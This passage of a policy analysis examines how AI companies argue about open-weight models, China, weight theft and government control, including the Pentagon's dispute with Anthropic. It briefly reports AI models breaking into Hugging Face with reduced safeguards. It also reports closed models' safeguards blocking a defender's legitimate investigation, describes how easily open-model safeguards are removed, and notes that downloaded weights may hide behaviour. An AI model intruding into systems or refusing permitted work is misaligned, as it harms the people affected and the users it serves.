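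These signers also had commercial reasons to sign. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that all the model developers among the first 25 signers already published weights, and that organizations running open models on their own machines are natural customers for Nvidia's chips. OpenAI signed only after its absence drew attention, so its signature is weak evidence of its motives.

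### OpenAI's distinction between American and Chinese models

In his March 2025 letter to the White House, Lehane compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and chips. He warned against building critical infrastructure on DeepSeek's models because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them. He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled". TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* found no direct evidence of state control and noted that a Chinese hedge fund owns the company.

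TechRadar also reported that OpenAI wanted to ban DeepSeek from government, military and intelligence work, but the letter contains no such request. Lehane proposed that data centers in trusted countries could be required to exclude Chinese equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks", presumably meaning Chinese models, as a condition of getting American technology.

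His privacy argument fits DeepSeek's app much better than its weights. The app sends users' data to a Chinese company, but anyone who downloads the model can run it on a server in the United States and send nothing abroad. The worry about manipulation does apply to downloaded weights, since nobody can yet inspect a model well enough to rule out hidden behavior.

Lehane did not extend these objections to American open models. He called choosing between open and closed AI "a false choice" and wrote that making open models available to developers in friendly countries would strengthen America's advantage. OpenAI was already planning an open model of its own, as *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* discussed (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025). It released two in August 2025. Before the release, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported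 that even this version did not reach the High threshold in its safety framework.

This was the right test for a model whose users can remove its safeguards, and OpenAI applied it to its own product. Passing the test also suited the company, because it could then please developers by releasing a model weaker than the ones it sold.

The most damaging evidence against OpenAI comes from Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser. In July 2026 he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", saying they discourage investment in frontier models. According to Сизов, he also argued that the government should create regulatory fear, uncertainty and doubt about the new models. He soon withdrew his claims that this was the White House's best strategy and that open weights necessarily slow progress.

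Ball's reason was investors' returns, not bioterrorism or stolen secrets, and critics suspect the companies of thinking much the same. But he was writing on his own behalf. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness".

Altman took a permissive position that October in a Politico interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. He wanted limits and testing only for frontier models, and opposed licensing models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happened as a result. Most open-weight models are behind the frontier, so this position would exempt nearly all of them. It would affect a company that published the weights of a frontier model, the kind of open model that would hurt OpenAI most.

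### What Anthropic's R1 test found

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of its test questions about turning biology into weapons, "even when formulated with a clearly malicious intent". But Anthropic added that R1 did not show capabilities that directly mattered to national security.

How much an open-weight model knows also matters more than its willingness to answer, because users could have trained away any refusals. Anthropic was more worried about how much its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew.

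Anthropic used the result to ask that the government be able to test any powerful model quickly, "foreign or domestic", and did not ask for restrictions on DeepSeek or open models. An official who remembered only that a Chinese model had answered questions about biological weapons might have wanted such restrictions, but Anthropic included the caveat in the same paragraph.

### What Anthropic would restrict

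Amodei set out Anthropic's position in a statement on July 27, 2026, three days after the open letter. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He argued that terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that China's most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

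He wanted three other things:

- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and action against smuggling;
- measures to deter large-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing, before release, of every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

The first two would slow Chinese developers without restricting publication. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while seeking to ban whatever makes these models good. He considers distillation learning from observation, much like training on books. But if open models could compete only by copying Anthropic's, Anthropic would have an understandable commercial reason to stop the copying, and doing so would leave independently developed models alone. Several specialists also think distillation contributes much less than that to open models'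 performance.

Only the third measure could restrict publication. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both of which could help someone make a pathogen. The company that keeps its weights private can add classifiers, monitor customers and ban suspicious accounts, and argue that its model is safe to offer. The company that wants to publish its weights can't rely on these safeguards, because users can run the model without them. If the testers take this into account, as they should, the first model could pass and the second could fail. A neutral test could therefore prevent publication once models reach a certain level of capability.

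Amodei partly acknowledges this by writing that open models may pose a higher risk. He wants tests rather than assumptions to determine whether they do, and he mentions training methods that might make open models safer. But he does not say what result a model would need to pass or what would happen to one that failed.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accuses the company of a double standard. Six weeks earlier, when Washington restricted Anthropic's model, the company had made much the same argument as the letter's signers. Anthropic's tone is somewhat inconsistent, but a company can object to a sudden restriction on a tested product and still want mandatory tests for everyone.

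### Google and Meta

Google sells access to its best models, the closed Gemini family, and publishes the weights of a smaller, weaker family called Gemma. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists Gemma among the leading open models. Google released Gemma 3 the day before it sent its March 2025 reply to the White House. If the government restricted open models, Google would lose some influence with developers but might gain customers for Gemini.

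Meta used to make the opposite argument about theft. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies were skilled and most technology companies were poorly defended. He argued that only a few large companies and America's adversaries would therefore have the closed models, while startups and universities went without. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

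Meta still signed the letter in July 2026, although French Tech Journal describes it as having "clammed up" and left the open frontier to Chinese laboratories. Its change of course supports both sides. Meta had no reason to protect the interests of its closed rivals, so its safety concern may have been real. But it had also begun spending enormous sums on its new laboratory, which gave it a reason to charge for its models.

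Zuckerberg's point about theft is good, but it depends on how well companies guard their weights. If a Chinese agent can take a closed model anyway, keeping it closed mainly inconveniences honest users. The December 2026 reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below strengthen this argument. A closed company that wants to argue against publication should fix its own security first.

### The 2024 inquiry and the 2025 export rule

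The companies had discussed open weights with the government before R1. In February 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked for public comments on models with widely available weights. OpenAI replied that open releases and paid access were both useful and that America should have both. It pointed out that it had cut off state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if they had held the weights. OpenAI was therefore making Lehane's "false choice" argument before the Trump administration took office.

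Anthropic took a similar view in a policy paper that March. It considered nearly all existing models safe to publish but doubted this would remain true at the frontier, and it wanted the same tests for everyone. Amodei's 2026 statement repeats this position, so Anthropic is less likely to have adopted it in response to the success of Kimi or DeepSeek.

NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks.

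The weight controls in the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but exempted models with published weights. They also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in guarding them when anyone could download a more powerful model. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

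Anthropic and OpenAI sent their letters while the rule was still on the books, so a company that wanted to use export controls against open-weight rivals had an obvious opportunity to object to the exemption for open-weight models. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on some weights but did not ask for the exemption to be removed. Lehane preferred light controls or none, which would have left open models at least as free as they were under the rule.

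Anthropic's reasoning has a gap, though. If a stolen frontier model would help China get around the chip controls, so would an equally capable model whose weights an American company had published. Anthropic may have left this out because American open models were not at the frontier, or because it wanted to avoid a conflict with Meta.

### Whom would the rules affect?

Amodei says that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

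| Proposal | Chinese developers that publish weights | Large American developers that publish weights | American startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: keep risky models out of trusted data centers | Main target | Not affected | Affected if they build on Chinese models |
| Anthropic: chip controls | Main target | Not affected | Not affected |
| Anthropic, June 2026: mandatory security programs | Hard to enforce | Affected above 10^25 operations | Exempt below the revenue and spending limits |
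| Anthropic, July 2026: tests before release | Affected only if China cooperates | Affected if the model is capable enough | Mostly exempt, since their models are weaker |
| Altman, October 2026: limits on frontier models | Not discussed | Affected only at the frontier | Mostly exempt |

The June 2026 thresholds would exempt a startup below both financial limits, however powerful its model. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the safety argument, since a small company's model could be just as dangerous, but a company trying to crush startups would not propose it.

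The thresholds treat large developers unevenly. At six operations per weight for each token, training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and over 15 trillion tokens, took nearly 4 × 10^25 operations, and Meta easily passes the financial test. DeepSeek's R1 was built on a model that uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The rules would thus have covered Meta's open 2024 model but not R1, the Chinese model that Anthropic had used as a warning, although R1 was better at reasoning.

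A developer that publishes weights could probably meet the security duties if lawmakers wrote them carefully, because it can guard a model during training and testing and then choose to release it. California's SB 53 and the 2023 White House commitments both allow this by covering only unreleased weights. Anthropic's proposal that security be stricter where a theft would do more harm would also help these developers, because stealing a model a week before its publication does little harm. Security duties conflict with publication only when a model is so dangerous that its developer has to protect it indefinitely, and anyone who accepts the safety argument would not want that model published.

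Repeated tests would cause more trouble for developers that publish their weights. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, according to Axios, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. If a model failed its second test, a developer that had published the weights could report the failure but couldn't restrict or withdraw the model, as the developer of a closed model could.

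Even exempt startups could suffer indirectly, because many of them build on larger companies' open models. If American law discouraged Meta, Nvidia and Google from publishing strong models, these startups would have to pay for closed ones or use Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says Chinese laboratories are already the global default for open weights, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open models would favor closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open ones. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. Until it does, mandatory tests would restrict American publishers more than Chinese ones, which is a poor result for anyone who cares mainly about competition with China.

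### How close and how dangerous are open models?

Open-weight models are now close to the frontier, which makes commercial motives a less natural explanation for warning about them than if they were years behind or harmless. According to Uren, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, depending on the task. The institute had tested Chinese models from mid-April, and Kimi K3 was a significant advance on them. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, likewise described the American lead in capabilities as "narrow".

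The gap varies widely between tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared K3 with several versions of Claude. When the models had to work out where people lived from a week of their posts, K3's median error was 26 kilometers and the best Claude model's was 20. On photographs, the errors were 385 and 37 kilometers. When the models wrote software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle, K3's software hit the target on 1.6% of launches and the best Claude model's on 20%. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are ahead and that open ones are worrying, and it reported both findings. But it also published its methods and the tests' limitations, including that the drone flights were simulated.

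The danger is clearest in hacking. Uren reports that research from May 2026 showed people can quickly remove an open model's safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards, which is roughly how an open model would behave with its safeguards removed. If open models stay four to seven months behind, they could carry out a similar attack between about November 2026 and February 2027. It may take somewhat longer, because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was stronger than anything OpenAI had released.

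The same incident also provides the best argument for open weights. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the companies that ran them could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which helped it analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The letter's signers similarly argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

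Amodei answers that biology may favor attackers much more than hacking does. A company can fix a software flaw in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years, even in an emergency. I find him more persuasive on biology and the signers more persuasive on hacking, which suggests testing the two separately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, is stricter than Amodei. It says developers should publish advanced models only with credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks.

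So the danger is real and could explain Anthropic's position without any commercial motive. It also gives a sincere company a reason to connect open models with weight security, because if anyone can download an equally capable model in six months, guarding today's weights protects against terrorists for only about six months, however much the company spends.

Anthropic would take nearly the same public position if its motive were commercial, because testing is popular and the burden it puts on open-weight rivals is easy to overlook. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so nobody can check whether it would hold its own release to the standard it proposes for others. It could make its position easier to judge by saying in advance which test results would allow a company to publish a frontier model's weights. If no realistic model could meet that standard, Masnick would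 be right that the policy amounts to a ban.

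## What happens when a safety measure is argued for as competition with China?

An official who decides that China must not get an American model has a reason to guard that model, but also a reason to want the next one built faster. People who argue for security as a way to compete with China, even sincerely, can therefore encourage faster development that they don't want.

### The race objection

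People who worry about AI risk object that talk of competition builds support for speed as well as security, and makes the two governments less likely to agree on limits. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this objection in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warning that the language of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and discourages cooperation.

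This reasoning can lead to calls for faster AI development. In November 2024, the US commission that advises Congress on China recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race towards AI that equals or surpasses people at all mental work. Such a program would need excellent security, but its purpose would be to build that AI quickly.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models the objection mathematically. Each team has some capability and gives up part of it to be safe. The team with the most capability left wins the race, and the chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's safety level, from 0 to 1. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

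Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by D, and enmity is e. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, its rival can overtake only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning that way is worth at most s − D to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to overtake if s is at most D/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

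With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8. If hostile rhetoric raises enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5, as the objectors fear. But if a theft cuts the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 even without the rhetoric. With these invented numbers, rhetoric that completely prevented theft would raise the expected safety level only if the chance of theft without it were above 50%.

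The model assumes that the leader uses its lead to work on safety, which Amodei told senators in 2023 that America should do. A company that used its lead to move faster would get no safety benefit from protecting that lead.

### Would secure weights make it easier to slow down?

The usual reply is that a country can't safely slow down while a rival can steal its best model. For example, in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies steal a leading American model, which keeps China close behind. In one of the two endings, the American company keeps using a later model that its researchers suspect is misaligned, partly because China is only about two months behind.

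Theft of model weights would also make an agreement harder to verify. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, and inspectors watched the large data centers in both countries. A government with a stolen model could improve it at a hidden site with much less computing power than training one from scratch would take. Neither country would know which models the other had, so each would be tempted to keep working in secret.

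But strong security can also make an agreement harder to verify. From the outside, an isolated network that few people can access looks much like a secret weapons program. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter each other from reckless bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. If they are right, defenses strong enough to stop China's best hackers would weaken that deterrent, and China might act before the defenses were ready. An agreement would probably have to let inspectors into the secure sites without giving them a chance to copy the weights.

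The reply defends weight security well but the China argument less well. RAND writes about the most capable states and Anthropic's safety policy about "top-tier states", which is enough to explain why strong security matters without naming China. A company could ask for clearances and threat intelligence in the same neutral terms, although officials who mostly care about China might then pay less attention.

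The evidence about speed is mixed. OpenAI used competition with China to argue against state AI laws, which supports the objection. But the same administration that asked for advice on American dominance later signed a safety accord with six AI companies, so the China argument has not blocked all safety measures. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as China and European countries do.

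The evidence on cooperation is also mixed. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony", but it also offered "constructive and professional discussions" and said the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, Xinhua reports. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Talk of a race has not stopped the two governments from meeting, but nobody can tell whether they would have agreed on more without it.

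### How Chinese officials responded

| Date in 2026 | Chinese response | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | Talks about limiting foreign access to top models and punishing AI theft | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos; American restrictions on Mythos and Fable |
| September 9 | A threat of countermeasures | American agencies' warning about distillation |
| September 13 | An article by the state security minister naming two American models | New American models with strong hacking abilities |
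| October 16 | Draft export controls on 23 AI technologies | The earlier talks with Chinese companies |

The June and July talks came closest to the American companies' argument about stolen weights. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies. According to one anonymous source, officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offense under China's existing national security law. Reuters could not establish whether or when the restrictions under discussion would take effect.

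The officials seem to have been reacting mostly to American models and policy. Two sources told Reuters that the authorities feared Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. The June order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cited a possible jailbreak of the models' hacking safeguards, had also just shown that the United States would limit foreigners' access to a model. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interprets the talks as an attempt to get the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington already had.

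But China had started protecting its AI industry before the June order. In April it told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. China might have moved towards stricter controls whatever American companies or officials had said.

In September, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The ministry was responding more directly to the US government than to American companies, which had contributed indirectly by publishing much of the evidence behind the accusations.

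Four days later, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen listed six risks from AI and put the threat to China's political system first, ahead of hacking. He also criticized foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". He used the language of a technology race himself, calling AI "the main arena of global technological competition" in Cowhig's translation.

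Anthropic's safety disclosures may have alarmed Chinese officials more than its remarks about China did. In April, the company announced that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws by itself. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) starts from that announcement and warns that such breakthroughs could intensify competition between countries. Li works at a Beijing think tank widely linked to Chen's ministry. Even a company that never mentioned China could worry it by describing a powerful hacking tool and refusing to sell it there. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes officials' private fear of a model they cannot get. That fear also gives China a stronger reason to steal Mythos, if only to find out what it can do.

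### China's own dual framing

China, too, has both a safety argument and a national security argument for the controls in its October draft. The safety argument could have come from an American company. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that non-state actors could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical systems and that AI must always remain under human control (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The spokesperson also said the controls were not aimed at any country. Yet in July, according to the Financial Times, the ministry had been discussing how to keep strategically important technologies from moving abroad or into Western ownership (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

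The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft also covers core technologies for large language models. If a model used restricted technology, a Chinese company would need permission to install it abroad for a customer, but not to sell access to it over the internet. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep the weights in China.

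The draft is much easier on open-weight models. Companies that want to publish AI technology could get almost immediate approval, and technology that is already public would be exempt. In July, officials had reportedly considered stopping foreigners from downloading the weights of China's best models, but the draft does little to protect weights that Chinese companies choose to publish. Even a dangerous model could qualify for the fast approval.

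American officials could easily see the Chinese controls as hostile, just as Chinese officials see American ones. Beijing Review, a state-run weekly, complained in August 2025 that American lawmakers were using AI security to contain rivals, citing proposals for "kill switches" and tracking devices in chips. It called the result a "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures make another feel less safe. Its examples came from governments. The companies' language about stolen weights does not appear to have provoked a specific Chinese measure, though it may have made American officials more willing to act.

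### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a risk

Anthropic had asked the government to help protect its models from hostile states, but in March 2026 the government decided that Anthropic was a security risk.

The dispute was over how the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use Claude. The department excluded Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contractual limits on its use, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's account, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and on February 26 it refused. Hegseth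 made the supply chain risk designation on March 3, and the department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The appeals court upheld the decision 2–1 on September 25. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to build Claude into its information systems created a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security concern. A developer can change a model's behavior by retraining it, so a military that depends on Claude also depends on the company's later decisions.

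A federal court in California had ruled the other way in August on a parallel designation under another law, finding it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations and laws. But they give conflicting impressions of the government's motives, since one court saw punishment and the other accepted a security judgment.

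On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel decisions that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for predicting another.

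CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct the government can treat as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. If the government can exclude a company for controlling its own product, many software suppliers could face the same argument.

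### Why this is different from weight security

Weight security protects a model from thieves and intruders, but the Pentagon was worried about what the model's owner might do. Perfect security against Chinese spies would not have reduced that worry, and it could have made the Pentagon more dependent on Anthropic by ensuring that only the company could change Claude.

The remedies also conflict. The Pentagon could gain independence by keeping its own copy of the weights and controlling updates. But that copy would also need protecting, and Anthropic would be giving up some of its safeguards in exchange for the government's trust, since it could no longer see or limit what the military did with that copy.

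Anthropic's proposed controls against secret changes by insiders, including the chief executive, overlap with the Pentagon's concern about hidden changes. An independent check of those controls could reassure the Pentagon on that point. It would not settle the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, because Anthropic stated its limits on those uses openly in its contracts.

There is no evidence that Anthropic's China argument caused the designation, but the argument makes the government's position easier to understand. An official who believes Anthropic's warning about the theft of even one model may conclude that the technology is too important for a private company to decide how the military uses it. The national security argument can therefore bring a company more government control as well as more protection, although Anthropic had asked for only limited amounts of each.

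### Do the two arguments change people's minds?

Zhang and Dafoe came close to testing the race objection in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly divided respondents into a control group and groups that read about national advantage, the dangers of an AI arms race, or humanity's common interests. All respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

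People who read about the dangers agreed more with cooperation than with investment. But across all the groups, answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), and only 29% of those who supported cooperation opposed more investment. Ordinary Americans apparently did not think they had to choose between competing with China and cooperating with it. That is mildly encouraging for companies that make both arguments, but the survey dates from 2018, well before most people had used a chatbot.

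Hoes and Gilardi's 2025 paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, describes three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The safety argument can therefore raise concern, but a worried person might want better security, slower development or neither.

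In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. If those answers are reliable, a company does not need to mention China to get public support for security. But Gallup did not present an argument about China to a random subset of respondents first, so the survey cannot show how many answers such an argument would have changed.

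None of these studies covered model weights, and all of them surveyed the public, although the companies mostly make the China argument to officials. A better experiment would give congressional staff the same proposal for stronger weight security, with one of three justifications assigned at random: terrorism, an escaped model or Chinese spies. Researchers would then ask whether the staff also supported a six-week delay to a new model, or talks with Beijing. If those who had read about spies supported the security but were less willing than the others to accept the delay or the talks, that would be good evidence for the race objection.
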